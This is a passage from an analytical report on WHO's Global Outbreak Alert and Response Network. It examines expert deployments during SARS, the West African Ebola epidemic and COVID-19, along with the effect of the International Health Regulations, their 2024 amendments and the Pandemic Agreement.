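Some of these findings were dead ends, but they still helped. A laboratory working alone on the Canadian samples might have spent weeks on metapneumovirus, but scientists in the network heard every day what others were finding in patients from Hong Kong, Singapore and Germany.

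### Clinicians and epidemiologists online

WHO set up similar networks for clinicians and epidemiologists on 17 March. More than 50 clinicians in 14 countries compared symptoms and treatments, helped define what counted as a SARS case and wrote guidelines on infection control. They also discussed which hospital procedures might spread the virus. A doctor whose hospital had its first SARS patient could learn from colleagues who had already treated dozens.

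The epidemiological network had 32 members from 11 institutions. WHO team members at the main outbreak sites joined its daily calls, so the people analysing the data could question those collecting it. Together they refined the case definitions, worked out how the virus was spreading and tracked cases that had crossed borders. The network's work contributed to a meeting in May that produced an agreed account of the disease's epidemiology.

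Remote analysis has a big advantage over deployment when several countries need help. A virologist in Rotterdam could work on samples from Germany in the morning and advise Singapore in the afternoon, without a visa or a month's leave. GOARN used remote support again during COVID-19.

But only some of the people involved worked remotely. Others had to take samples from infectious patients and persuade hospitals to change their routines. Samples also had to cross borders, and James LeDuc and Anne Pflieger of CDC, writing in the Institute of Medicine volume, recall serious difficulty in obtaining and transporting them. The virtual networks worked best on questions that experts could answer from material sent to them, and relied on people in the affected places to send it.

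### Why the outbreak ended

The laboratories' success in identifying the cause probably did little to stop the outbreak. The first antibody tests worked reliably only from about day 10 or day 20 of the illness, depending on the test, which was too late to identify patients before they infected others. Early genetic tests missed many cases. On 28 April, Viet Nam became the first country to stop local transmission, only 12 days after the network announced the cause.

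Hospitals and health departments stopped SARS with much older methods: finding patients early, isolating them, tracing and quarantining their contacts, and protecting hospital staff. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*, a review written ten years later, credits these measures for the eventual success. Mackenzie, Drury and their colleagues at WHO had good reason to promote GOARN, but they wrote in the Institute of Medicine volume that national authorities ultimately brought SARS under control, with WHO as a catalyst and coordinator.

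This was possible because people with SARS generally became most infectious several days after their symptoms began, when many were already in hospital. Isolating the sick therefore prevented most further infections, which it could not do for a disease that spreads widely before people feel ill. The same pattern made hospitals dangerous. In Hanoi, WHO's epidemiologists found that 63% of the patients were health workers. Most patients infected few other people, but a small number infected many.

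The best case for crediting GOARN is Viet Nam, where the government accepted help early and contained a severe hospital outbreak within two months. GAO thought this cooperation may have made the outbreak less severe. In Guangdong, by contrast, cases peaked in mid-February and fell every week through May, so the decline began well before any foreign team arrived. Nobody fully understood why at the time, but better infection control and faster admission to hospital probably helped.

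The global alert may have helped more than the field teams did. The large early outbreaks in Hanoi, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto all began before the alert. WHO reported that, outside China, every country that imported cases after the alert of 15 March prevented further spread or kept it very low, and many hospital staff said the warning had helped them recognise patients. WHO was judging its own work, but the difference in spread before and after the alert was large. The field teams deserve part of the credit for the alert, because WHO consulted its people in Hanoi, Hong Kong and Beijing before issuing the first version.

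National measures therefore did the most to contain the SARS virus, which was unusually vulnerable to them. GOARN helped countries start these measures sooner and supplied skills that some lacked.

### Serving several countries at once

The World Health Assembly endorsed GOARN in late May 2003, while the outbreak continued. It urged member states to keep working with the network and assist it "as the operational arm of the global response", and asked WHO's director-general to strengthen the network. This was stronger than the recognition of 2001, but it did not oblige any country to provide experts.

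Mackenzie and colleagues call SARS the network's first major test and say it showed how hard it was to find and deploy teams for several countries at the same time. GAO found that the outbreak had stretched GOARN's staff to capacity. WHO officials in China told GAO that they could not get experienced epidemiologists or hospital infection control specialists through the network and eventually had to look elsewhere. Sustaining the response over time was also difficult.

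Some partners also complained that GOARN, the regional office and WHO's country offices were sending them poorly coordinated requests for staff. At a Steering Committee meeting in June 2003, participants suggested giving the regions more capacity to coordinate deployments.

WHO disputed part of GAO's assessment, saying that limited resources had challenged its response but not constrained it. GAO replied that failing to find the right specialists or keep the response going was a significant constraint. GAO's position is better supported, since WHO's own officials in China had described the shortage. GAO recommended that the US government help expand the pool of experts.

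CDC's experience shows how quickly even a large pool of experts can run low. The United States had few cases and no deaths, yet more than 800 CDC staff worked on the response at home, while 84 went abroad. LeDuc and Pflieger write that CDC soon saw it didn't have enough staff to keep replacing those in the field, and began looking for others in state health departments, hospitals and universities. The outbreak peaked before the shortage became serious. A senior CDC official told GAO that if SARS had spread widely in the United States, the agency might not have been able to send so many people to Asia.

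## The International Health Regulations: consent and confidentiality

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries. Governments began calling for a revision in 1995, after an outbreak of plague in India, but finished one only after SARS. The World Health Assembly adopted the new text on 23 May 2005, and it came into force in mid-2007, seven years after GOARN's founding. The revision made WHO legally responsible for providing the kind of help GOARN already supplied. It also stopped GOARN's partners from receiving some early news about outbreaks.

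### What states must report

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) cover any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever its cause, while the old rules covered three diseases. A state must assess health events on its territory with a standard decision tool. If an event may qualify as an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths, and say when necessary what support it needs. These messages go through the National IHR Focal Point, a national contact centre that WHO can reach at any hour. This centre is separate from the focal points in GOARN's partner institutions.

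WHO can use news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to report an event, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify the information. The state then has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows.

These deadlines might have helped in 2003, when 19 days passed between Guangdong's internal report on SARS and China's official report to WHO. Under the revised regulations, China would probably have had to notify WHO within about a day of an assessment like Guangdong's. But a province could still keep its findings from the national government, and WHO cannot punish a state that misses a deadline.

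### Help only with consent

Under Article 13 of the regulations, if a state asks for help responding to an outbreak, WHO must provide technical guidance and assistance and assess how well the control measures are working. When necessary, this includes mobilising international teams of experts to work on site. Article 13 does not name GOARN, but Mackenzie and colleagues wrote that the network would do most of this work.

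When WHO learns of an event that may be an international emergency, it must offer, without waiting to be asked, to help the affected state assess the danger. The offer may include foreign experts. Once the director-general has declared an emergency, as happened with Ebola in West Africa in 2014, WHO may offer further assistance.

The state can refuse all of these offers, and WHO cannot send a field team without its agreement. Sara Davies of Griffith University stressed this need for consent in *Preparing for Pandemics through Surveillance*, written for the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano soon after the revised rules took effect. If a state refuses, the one response the 2005 text gives WHO is that it may tell other states what it knows, provided the risk is serious enough.

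Even a legal right to enter a country might not help a team much, because the team would still depend on the government for access to hospitals and patient records, as WHO's experts found in Beijing during SARS.

Governments can also get help without going through GOARN. Davies noted that CDC had set up disease detection centres in six countries, including China and Kenya. GOARN shared the specimens its teams collected with its network of laboratories, but the CDC centres did not. She worried that such bilateral arrangements would let governments monopolise the response to an outbreak and the samples from it.

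The regulations require WHO to help a state that asks, but they do not require anyone to lend WHO the experts. Under Article 13, states "should provide, to the extent possible" support for a WHO-led response when WHO requests it. The article places no such duty on the universities and aid organisations in GOARN. WHO therefore needs volunteers to meet its own legal obligation in any large response.

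The regulations gave every state five years, with extensions of up to four years, to build its own capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. This should eventually reduce the need for foreign help, and Mackenzie and colleagues expected it to change what countries asked GOARN for. But gaps remained when the World Health Assembly reviewed progress in May 2012.

### The Outbreak Verification List

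In GOARN's early years, WHO sent out a weekly list of suspected and confirmed outbreaks called the Outbreak Verification List. Mackenzie and colleagues say the subscribers included WHO staff, UN agencies, national health authorities, specialist laboratories, training programmes for field epidemiologists and aid organisations. Many were also GOARN partners. A laboratory that read about a suspected case of Ebola could check its supplies and see which staff were free before any government had asked for help.

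WHO discontinued the list because of confidentiality requirements that Mackenzie and colleagues call "implicit" in the revised regulations. No article mentions the list, but Article 11 restricts how WHO shares outbreak information. It requires WHO to send states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. It gives extra protection to what a state reports about its own outbreak. WHO normally cannot make these reports generally available to other states unless it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. There are also exceptions for outbreaks that the state probably cannot control and for those that need immediate international measures. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with emailing news of suspected outbreaks to hundreds of subscribers.

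In place of the list, GOARN's Operational Support Team set up a website where partners could see alerts, requests for assistance and plans for missions. The site keeps partners informed once WHO is ready to involve them, but it gives them less time to prepare. They have no privileged access to the confidential information WHO shares with the national contact centres.

The change probably hurt some partners more than others. A national public health agency may still get early news through its own government, while a university or an aid organisation has to rely on public reports or wait for an alert. There seem to be no published figures on how much preparation time partners have lost.

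WHO could recover some of that time within the existing rules, because Article 11 allows wider sharing if the state that supplied the information agrees. While a government decides whether to request a team, WHO could ask its permission to warn a few partners with the right skills, on condition that they keep the information confidential. AI institutes might need similar permission from companies before sharing secrets about the companies' models.

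### Do states report more readily?

The main argument for confidentiality is that it encourages governments to report earlier. A government that announces a suspected outbreak may lose trade and tourists over a false alarm. If it can tell WHO privately, it can get advice without that risk.

There is little evidence on whether this has worked. According to Davies's analysis for Real Instituto Elcano, WHO's restricted website for health events received information on 231 events between June 2007 and February 2008, only 10% of them through the national contact centres. In 2000, WHO staff had found that unofficial sources supplied 71% of first reports. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since governments may have reported some of the other 90% by another route. The new system was also only months old, so the figures cannot show that the regulations failed, but they give no sign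 that states had become more open.

Confidentiality cannot help a government report an outbreak it has not detected. Davies pointed out that many of the countries at greatest risk had few health workers and little laboratory capacity. Other governments might know about an outbreak but not report it because they feared a political crisis more than they valued WHO's advice.

WHO also relied on governments' fear of exposure. Its officials argued that news of an outbreak would get out anyway, so a government would do better to involve WHO early than to have the media and other countries shame it later. Davies doubted this would work on a government with strong political reasons for silence, and thought shaming could make later cooperation harder. Shaming could also weaken developing countries' support for the whole surveillance effort.

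Partners have certainly lost information, while the gain in reporting is plausible but unproven. WHO probably still made the right choice, because if confidentiality persuaded just one government to report something like SARS a few weeks earlier, that could easily outweigh the loss of many early warnings to partners.

### What the 2024 amendments changed

The World Health Assembly amended the regulations again on 1 June 2024. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the changes would take effect on 19 September 2025 for most states and on 19 September 2026 for four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments. States could also reject the new changes. In April 2026 the new amendments applied to 182 of 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page, and that number may since have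 risen to as many as 186.

The amendments affect expert help in several places:

| Question | 2005 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| When must WHO help with a response? | When a state asks | When a state asks or accepts an offer from WHO |
| What can WHO do if a state refuses its offer to help assess a serious risk? | It may tell other states | It should tell other states |
| Does Article 13 require states to support a WHO-led response? | They should, to the extent possible, when WHO asks | They must undertake to help when WHO or another state asks, subject to their laws and resources |
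| Should a state consult WHO about an event it does not have to notify? | It may | It should |

The amended text keeps the consent rule. A government may find it easier to accept an offer than to ask for help, but WHO could already make offers under the 2005 text, and a government that wanted to accept one could send a request. The stronger wording on refusals may matter more, because a state that refuses an offer now has more reason to expect that other countries will find out.

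The new duty to support a WHO-led response is also weaker than it looks. A state can say it lacks the resources, and the amendments do not require it to keep experts ready or release a set number of them. Two of the three examples of support in the new paragraph concern medicines, vaccines and other health products. The third is general support for WHO's work under Article 13, which could include lending experts.

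The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Declaring one does not give WHO the power to send teams, and neither does the regulations' expert roster. The roster predates the amendments, and WHO uses it to fill the committees that advise it on emergencies and on the regulations.

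A new committee of member states is meant to help put the regulations into practice. It was due to first meet from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference covered technical cooperation between states and the handling of acute health events, so states could use it to discuss what partners need to know. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, objected that the draft would weaken states' oversight of WHO.

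### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, comes closer than the regulations to asking governments to maintain a supply of experts. Under Article 7 (WHO, 2025), each country is to try to set up its own emergency health teams. Building on these, countries are to take measures to strengthen and mobilise a "global health emergency workforce". But each country need act only within its capacities, and the workforce can still deploy to affected states only "upon their request".

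The Pandemic Agreement is not in force, and countries cannot sign it until they have finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result from them. The draft annex was due at the 2026 World Health Assembly, but negotiators needed more time and all member states supported an extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The new target is the May 2027 assembly, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed on 13 November. The agreement will then take effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it. The assembly has urged states to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic comes first.

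### Does a voluntary network need a treaty?

GOARN's early record suggests that experts can cross borders without a treaty written for the purpose. For seven years before the revised regulations applied, the network ran missions that included the response to SARS and help for Indonesia and Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami. During this time it had the World Health Assembly's endorsement, but no state had a legal duty to lend it anyone. In 2011, evaluators judged that GOARN had been effective over its first nine years, and the revised regulations were in force for only about the last two.

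The deployment records do not show an obvious jump after 2007 either. Of the four operations that account for most deployments in the Western Pacific, two came before the revised regulations and two after. This is weak evidence, because the number of deployments depends mainly on which emergencies happen, but it gives no reason to think that GOARN needed the treaty to deploy people.

However, GOARN always had the backing of WHO, an organisation with its own treaty. WHO's constitution dates from the 1940s, and by 2000 WHO had offices in many countries, working relations with health ministries and a place in the UN security system. GOARN could use all of this from the start. Its early success is therefore weak evidence of how a voluntary network would manage without such a host.

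Binding rules are most useful when a government would rather keep quiet, as China's did in early 2003. A voluntary network can't require such a government to respond. The revised regulations at least give WHO the right to ask questions and expect an answer within a day. Binding rules do much less to increase the supply of experts, which ran short during SARS. Neither the amended regulations nor the Pandemic Agreement would require a partner to release experts.

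## Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2016

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 was far larger than all earlier Ebola outbreaks combined. By 31 March 2016 WHO had reported 28,652 cases and 11,325 deaths, according to *Overview, Control Strategies, and Lessons Learned in the CDC Response*. Almost all were in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. GOARN's first team set out a week after laboratory tests confirmed the virus, but the epidemic still ran out of control for months.

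GOARN had done much better in Gulu, Uganda, in 2000, when its partners sent 120 people to an outbreak in one country. Mackenzie and colleagues report that CDC set up a laboratory in one of the town's two main hospitals, the first successful use of a field laboratory for rapid diagnosis in such an outbreak. When the virus reached Masindi, 170 km to the south, the same laboratory tested patients there. The outbreak caused hundreds of casualties. Uganda had no recorded Ebola outbreak before Gulu, so inexperience alone cannot explain why West Africa fared worse. But in West Africa the virus crossed borders early and reached three capital cities, which Ebola had never done before.

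### A quick start and an early departure

Guinea's health authorities reported a cluster of unexplained deaths on 13 March 2014. A joint team from the health ministry and WHO set out the next day, and Guinea notified WHO of a confirmed Ebola outbreak on 21 March. These dates come from the WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic in West Africa* (2014). WHO's Africa office published the first public report on 23 March. On 25 March WHO gave the outbreak the second of its three emergency grades, which meant moderate support. The first GOARN team travelled to Guinea on 28 March under a senior WHO field epidemiologist.

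By then the virus had been spreading for about three months. WHO later traced the first probable case to a two-year-old who fell ill in late December in Meliandou, a village near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. GOARN could not respond during those months because nobody knew there was an outbreak.

WHO (2015) counts 112 experts sent to West Africa by 5 May 2014 in *Key events in the WHO response to the Ebola outbreak*, its history of the first year. GOARN partners supplied 33, WHO's internal surge system 68, and other sources 10, which leaves one person unaccounted for. Guinea received 87, Liberia 20 and Sierra Leone one, and four went to WHO's regional office. The experts included medical anthropologists and communication specialists, because many communities were resisting the control measures.

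Reported cases in Guinea dipped in mid-April, and Liberia reported no new ones between 9 April and the end of May. Experts began to leave, and the GOARN operation wound down by mid-May, according to *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017), a historian's account that draws on interviews with responders and WHO's internal emails. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola expert whom CDC had sent to Guinea, went home that month believing that cases had peaked. On 19 May Guinea's health minister told the World Health Assembly that five of the country's six main areas of transmission were coming under control.

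The lull was probably misleading. Many people distrusted the foreign teams, and rumours spread that treatment centres were stealing blood, so some of the sick stayed away and went uncounted.

David Heymann, who helped design GOARN, told Honigsbaum that the partners had left too soon. He said GOARN normally stays until 42 days, or two full incubation periods, have passed without a case. That rule would have kept the teams in Guinea, where new cases never stopped. It would have helped less in Liberia, where the 42 days after 9 April ended on 21 May, two days before the patient who started the country's second wave reached a hospital there after travelling from Sierra Leone. Heymann was also speaking with hindsight. In May 2014 he had told a meeting in London that, with proper hygiene, Ebola was too virulent to sustain transmission.

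GOARN may have been more likely to leave early because it relies on borrowed staff, whose employers have good reason to want them back when cases fall.

### The Steering Committee steps in

Cases rose again within weeks. Sierra Leone confirmed its outbreak on 26 May. By 26 June the three countries had reported 635 cases (WHO, 2014).

Senior officials in Geneva still opposed declaring an international emergency. Keiji Fukuda, the assistant director-general responsible for outbreaks, warned Director-General Margaret Chan in a June briefing note that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for epidemic diseases, wrote on 4 June that the recommendations attached to a declaration could hurt the countries without helping fight the disease. When the emails came out in 2015, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told Medical Xpress (2015)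 that this was like not calling the fire brigade for fear its engines would disturb the neighbours.

GOARN's Steering Committee discussed the epidemic on 23 June. Its members included several people from Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which was treating patients in the region and had warned that the outbreak was out of control. The committee wanted WHO to lead the response more strongly, because no other agency had the necessary mandate, senior staff and presence in the affected countries. It sent Chan a message and a report on 27 June.

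The committee gave institutions whose staff had seen the epidemic a direct line to the director-general, though it had no authority to change WHO's emergency grade or make any declaration. WHO's own fieldworkers in Conakry, Guinea's capital, had urged a "drastic change of course" in April, with little effect. Partners could say the same thing without going through the fieldworkers' managers.

It is less clear how much effect the message had. WHO's history calls it a turning point and says Chan immediately took personal charge, declared the highest emergency grade and set in motion a meeting of African health ministers. But WHO had announced that meeting on 26 June, the day before the message went to Chan. WHO declared the highest grade about four weeks after the message, on 24 July according to its *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak Response Plan in West Africa* (2014) or on 26 July according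 to the regional committee. The plan attributes the decision to the severity of the outbreak and to a traveller who had carried the virus from Liberia to Nigeria. Chan said in 2015 that this traveller's case, in late July, was the first sign of a possible global emergency.

The committee may still have helped, since its members could have passed on their concerns informally before 27 June. The ministers who met in Accra, Ghana, on 2–3 July also asked WHO to lead, and their communiqué, which the UN published, called on WHO to send experts "especially through GOARN". At the least, the partners seem to have recognised the danger about a month before WHO's leaders acted on it.

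Chan declared an international emergency on 8 August, 42 days after the committee's message and 140 days after Guinea's notification.

### Two accounts of the delay

In January 2015 WHO's Executive Board asked for an independent assessment of the response. Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, chaired the six-member Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which interviewed staff, read confidential documents and visited the three countries.

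The panel called the delays in declaring an emergency "significant and unjustifiable". Experienced staff had sent warnings, but either the warnings did not reach WHO's leaders or the leaders did not grasp their importance. WHO was reluctant to challenge governments and worried about the economic damage a declaration might do. Critics had also attacked WHO for declaring an emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was mild.

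Authority was a problem at every level of WHO. The panel wanted country representatives to have firm backing from their superiors when they told a government something unwelcome. Outbreak teams at the time answered to regional directors, and budget cuts had left the core emergency team for the whole African region with fewer than ten people. The panel proposed that in the most serious emergencies, regional and country emergency teams should report directly to a single head of emergencies, who would have full operational authority.

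WHO had no core funds for emergency response. Less than a quarter of its programme budget came from membership dues, whose purchasing power had fallen by a third since 2000. Donors had earmarked most of the rest for particular purposes.

The panel "consistently heard that deployments were too short". People kept arriving and leaving, some lacked the right expertise, and a few were unsure whom they reported to. WHO also had no agreed policies on medical evacuation, insurance or death benefits for the people it sent, and had to negotiate them during the epidemic.

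The panel's final report mentions GOARN once, in a passage recommending that WHO and its partners keep trained and vetted people on standby. The panel added that partners need to supply experts in coordination and leadership, the biggest gaps in the response. GOARN's training courses were meant to fix the same shortage. The panel did not assess GOARN separately, but its criticism of short deployments applies to the network, since most GOARN missions at the time lasted one to four weeks.

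WHO's history, written before the panel began work, is more favorable to WHO. In it, WHO stresses that it had been responding to the outbreak and issuing warnings before the August declaration. At a press conference on 8 April, officials called the outbreak one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks they had faced. WHO also points to weak health systems, mobile populations and public fear, and says that it carried most of the logistical and technical burden from the start.

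The two accounts mostly agree about the dates but differ over how strong the early warnings were, and the panel's view is more convincing. WHO's budget requests suggest that in the spring it did not expect a large epidemic. It asked donors for $4.8 million in March and April. At the end of July, WHO and the three governments together asked for $71 million. Donors gave about $7 million in response to the first appeals, more than WHO had requested. The small size of the request therefore limited the early response more than donors' reluctance did, although the panel also heard that money was slow to reach country offices.

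### Did help arrive too late?

The first experts responded fairly quickly. The joint team left one day after the first report, and CDC and GOARN both had people on their way to Guinea within about a week of confirmation. This was slower than the 24 hours in Gulu, but the extra days mattered little because the virus had already been spreading for three months.

The second round of help came too late. CDC activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July, a month before WHO's declaration. The US and British governments announced plans for treatment centres only on 8 September. *Ebola in West Africa* (Frieden and Damon, 2015), by CDC's director and a colleague, describes a model of the epidemic in Liberia in which each month of delay in scaling up the response roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak.

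| Point in the response | Reported cases | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea notifies WHO, 21 March 2014 | 49 | 0.2% |
| Day before the Steering Committee's message, 26 June | 635 | 2% |
| Just before WHO's top grade, 23 July | 1,093 | 4% |
| Nine days before the international declaration, 30 July | 1,360 | 5% |
| 24 October | 11,802 | 41% |
| 31 March 2016 | 28,652 | 100% |

The early figures are probably too low because many sick people avoided treatment centres. Even so, the great majority of infections came after the partners asked WHO for stronger leadership.

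Nigeria had a better result with the same virus. An infected passenger from Liberia landed in Lagos on 20 July. CDC sent experts within 72 hours and, over the following weeks, helped bring in more than 50 people from Nigeria's field epidemiology training programme. Leaders from the national polio campaign helped run the response. Staff identified more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check on them. The outbreak ended after 19 further cases. The foreign experts arrived quickly, but they also found trained local staff and a working chain of command when they got there.

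### Were there too few people?

GOARN's partners had supplied 33 experts by early May, compared with 120 over the whole of the Gulu outbreak. Gulu is a fairer comparison than the average earlier Ebola outbreak, because most were much smaller. Honigsbaum cites the scholar Kamradt-Scott, who defended WHO by pointing out that it had sent an average of only two to five experts to earlier outbreaks. The spring response was generous by that standard.

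The network later sent far more people. *Infection prevention and control of the Ebola outbreak in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Cooper, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) puts GOARN's total for the epidemic at over 900 technical experts, about a quarter of all those Salmon and Effler counted for the network's first 24 years.

Frieden and Damon report that CDC alone had coordinated more than 1,400 deployments to the three countries by 2015. Its staff had worked more than 50,000 days there by July 2015, equal to over 40% of the days worked on all GOARN missions between 2000 and 2024. Dahl, Kinzer and colleagues, in *CDC's Response to the 2014–2016 Ebola Epidemic*, count about 1,450 responders by the end of March 2016, 455 of whom went more than once.

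These totals are hard to compare exactly because GOARN's is for experts and Frieden and Damon's is for deployments, and some CDC staff may have gone through GOARN and appear in both. GOARN's total also can't be added to the 950 or more technical experts in a WHO summary published by Infection Control Today, because many are probably the same people. Still, the CDC alone seems to have sent about 50% more people than GOARN, a network of well over a hundred institutions.

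Other organisations had to build up their contributions during the epidemic. The African Union sent more than 850 health workers from 18 countries, according to *South-South cooperation as a mechanism to strengthen public health services in Africa*. ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, made its first major contribution to an outbreak response in the field by sending experts to Guinea through GOARN.

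By September there was a severe shortage of staff, mostly of kinds GOARN was never meant to provide. Fukuda told reporters that WHO lacked doctors, nurses, drivers, contact tracers, ambulances and beds. In CDC's model, the epidemic declined once more than 70% of patients were effectively isolated and burials were safe. Meeting those conditions required treatment centres and burial teams across three countries. A few hundred visiting specialists could help design that system, but there were too few of them to staff it.

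Foreign experts could help local people do the work. In Liberia, a national task force supported by WHO and CDC wrote one set of rules for protecting health workers from infection. By the end of September 2014 it had trained 120 instructors, who had taught more than 4,000 health workers by December. Cooper and colleagues credit the common rules with reducing the harm from constant turnover among foreign staff, many of whom could not stay long. Frieden and Damon conclude that GOARN needed more people, with a wider range of skills, who could deploy quickly and stay longer. Both were CDC officials assessing another organisation, but the panel and the Liberian task force encountered the same problem.

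### Could anyone escalate the response?

Chan already had the power to raise the emergency grade and, after consulting an expert committee, to declare an international emergency. The fieldworkers and partners who wanted her to use that power had no authority to do either themselves.

Honigsbaum doubts that weak leadership is the main explanation. He argues that by 2014 experts had come to see Ebola as a disease of remote villages that simple hygiene and a few specialists could contain. His argument is persuasive for the spring, when even veterans such as Rollin and Heymann underestimated the danger, but less so for late June and July. By then cases were rising in all three countries, and GOARN's own partners had told WHO that the response needed stronger leadership.

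WHO had reason to fear a declaration. After it, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which made it harder to get staff and supplies in. But the declaration also brought in money and political attention. WHO could have raised its internal grade in June without an international declaration. Raising the grade would have committed WHO to sending more people and finding more money.

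Failure to escalate therefore probably did the most damage between late June and early August, and after that the main obstacle was a shortage of people. Many governments hesitated to send doctors and nurses because so many health workers were catching Ebola and WHO could not guarantee good care for those who fell ill. Some would have hesitated even if escalation had come in June, because no evacuation arrangements were ready, but they would have been dealing with hundreds of cases instead of thousands.

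### Repairs after the epidemic

The panel considered whether the world needed a new agency for health emergencies. It estimated that one would take one to two years to set up and cost at least $100 million to start, plus at least $100 million a year in overheads, and decided that strengthening WHO made more sense. In 2016, WHO created its Health Emergencies Programme, which combined its work on outbreaks and humanitarian crises as the panel had recommended.

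The panel also supported a "no-regrets" policy, under which WHO sends a predictable level of staff and funding at the start of an emergency, even if less turns out to be needed. This policy would have suited the spring of 2014, because keeping a small team in Guinea through May, even if it proved unnecessary, would have cost far less than the epidemic did.

In May 2015, the World Health Assembly agreed to create a contingency fund to pay for the first weeks of a response. The director-general can release money from it without waiting for donors to answer an appeal. The target was $100 million, about 20 times what WHO requested in the spring of 2014. But governments contribute voluntarily, so the fund can run low, and somebody still has to decide that an outbreak is serious enough to use the fund.

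Another recommendation was to create an intermediate alert, because the director-general could declare a full international emergency but nothing short of one. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations instead added a level above the full emergency, which would not have helped in June 2014.

National agencies changed how they supply people. CDC first had to get 50 people into the field within 30 days, and at the peak it kept well over 200 there each day (Robinson, Sheridan and colleagues, *Safe and Effective Deployment of Personnel to Support the Ebola Response*). Finding and preparing so many staff at short notice strained its personnel systems, so it set up a Global Rapid Response Team with a core of dedicated staff and a much larger roster drawn from across the agency (Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues, 2017, *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure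 Global Health Security*).

The team had more than 400 trained experts who could leave at short notice and stay for up to six months. *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions* reports that CDC mobilised them more than 420 times between September 2015 and June 2017, for over 14,000 days of work in the field or at its headquarters. The average was about 33 days, the same as for GOARN's experts, though those who worked on the Zika epidemic averaged 44 days. Most evidently did not stay for the full six months.

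Britain followed in 2016 with the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, the standing team that later went to Ethiopia. The team's members don't need a hospital or university to release them when a request arrives, and the team adds to GOARN's supply of experts instead of competing with it.

Standing teams are easier to release for deployment than volunteers, but they cost money even in years with few outbreaks. They also belong to one government, which can keep them at home or cut their budget. GOARN can draw on a wider range of skills and languages, so the two work best together.

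### Ebola outbreaks since 2018

The first big test of the reforms came in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where health authorities declared an outbreak on 1 August 2018. It lasted almost two years and killed nearly 2,300 people, the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record at the time. Responders had an effective vaccine, which responders in 2014 had lacked, but they were working amid an armed conflict. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 July 2019, nearly a year after the outbreak began. This time it already had a large operation on the ground, so the late declaration was a weaker sign of a failure to respond.

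In 2025 Congo ended an outbreak in Kasai province in about three months, with 64 cases. The reforms may not explain this, because Congo had achieved a similar result before them. Ebola broke out there in August 2014, while the West African epidemic was still growing, and local teams ended the outbreak within three months, with 66 cases. Honigsbaum attributes this to their work with communities, including safe burials that respected local customs. The Congolese virologist Jean-Jacques Muyembe, later a member of the assessment panel, led that response. He was in Liberia when the outbreak began and went home at once because his own country needed him.

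## COVID-19: when every country needs its own experts

In early 2020, outbreak experts almost everywhere had the same reason to stay home that Muyembe had in 2014. COVID-19 killed more than 16 million people in its first two years, according to WHO's *Global health emergency corps framework* (2025). GOARN sent 249 experts to 46 countries and areas from January 2020 to early May 2023, according to Salmon and colleagues. It had sent more than 900 to the West African Ebola epidemic, where almost all the cases were in three countries.

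### Why a shared emergency defeats a pool

A pool of experts works as long as its members need extra people at different times. Suppose countries A and B each employ ten epidemiologists. Each needs five for routine work and 15 during a serious outbreak. If an outbreak hits only A, B can lend its five spare epidemiologists, and A has the 15 it needs. If an outbreak hits both countries, they need 30 epidemiologists and have 20. Lending would then reduce one country's shortage only by increasing the other's.

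This is correlated demand, in which the same emergency makes all members of a pool need their experts at once. It can ruin a pool even if outbreaks become no more common. Suppose countries A and B each have a 10% chance of a serious outbreak in any year. If the risks are independent, B is free to help in 90% of the years when A has an outbreak, but if every outbreak hits both countries, B is never free. Each country's own risk is 10% in both cases, so neither could discover the problem from its own records.

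Adding members doesn't solve the shortage. If only A had an outbreak, a third country like the other two could send five more epidemiologists. In a shared outbreak, it would need 15 and have only ten. Recruiting more partners therefore helps GOARN a lot with ordinary outbreaks and much less with a pandemic.

Real pandemics are less uniform than the example. Waves of infection peak at different times in different places, and one country may have a kind of specialist that another lacks. In principle, a pool can move people from places past their peak to places approaching one. But an employer who expects another wave at home may refuse to release staff, even in a quiet month. A senior CDC official raised a similar worry after SARS.

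### What GOARN managed to send

The most detailed evidence comes from the Western Pacific. Salmon and colleagues used GOARN's online platform to identify the region's COVID-19 deployments between 1 January 2020 and 5 May 2023. They also grouped the experts' debriefing comments by theme to find out what had gone wrong.

Seventy-two experts made 89 deployments to 12 countries and areas and spent 4,558 days in the field. Papua New Guinea received 29 of the deployments, the Philippines 22 and China 19. That is fewer than four people in the field on an average day, for a region of 1.9 billion people. The median stay was 36 days, but the mean was about 51, because some people stayed for months.

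| Period | Deployments to the Western Pacific for COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| January to March 2020 | 24 |
| April to June 2020 | 2 |
| July to December 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 30 |
| 2022 | 24 |

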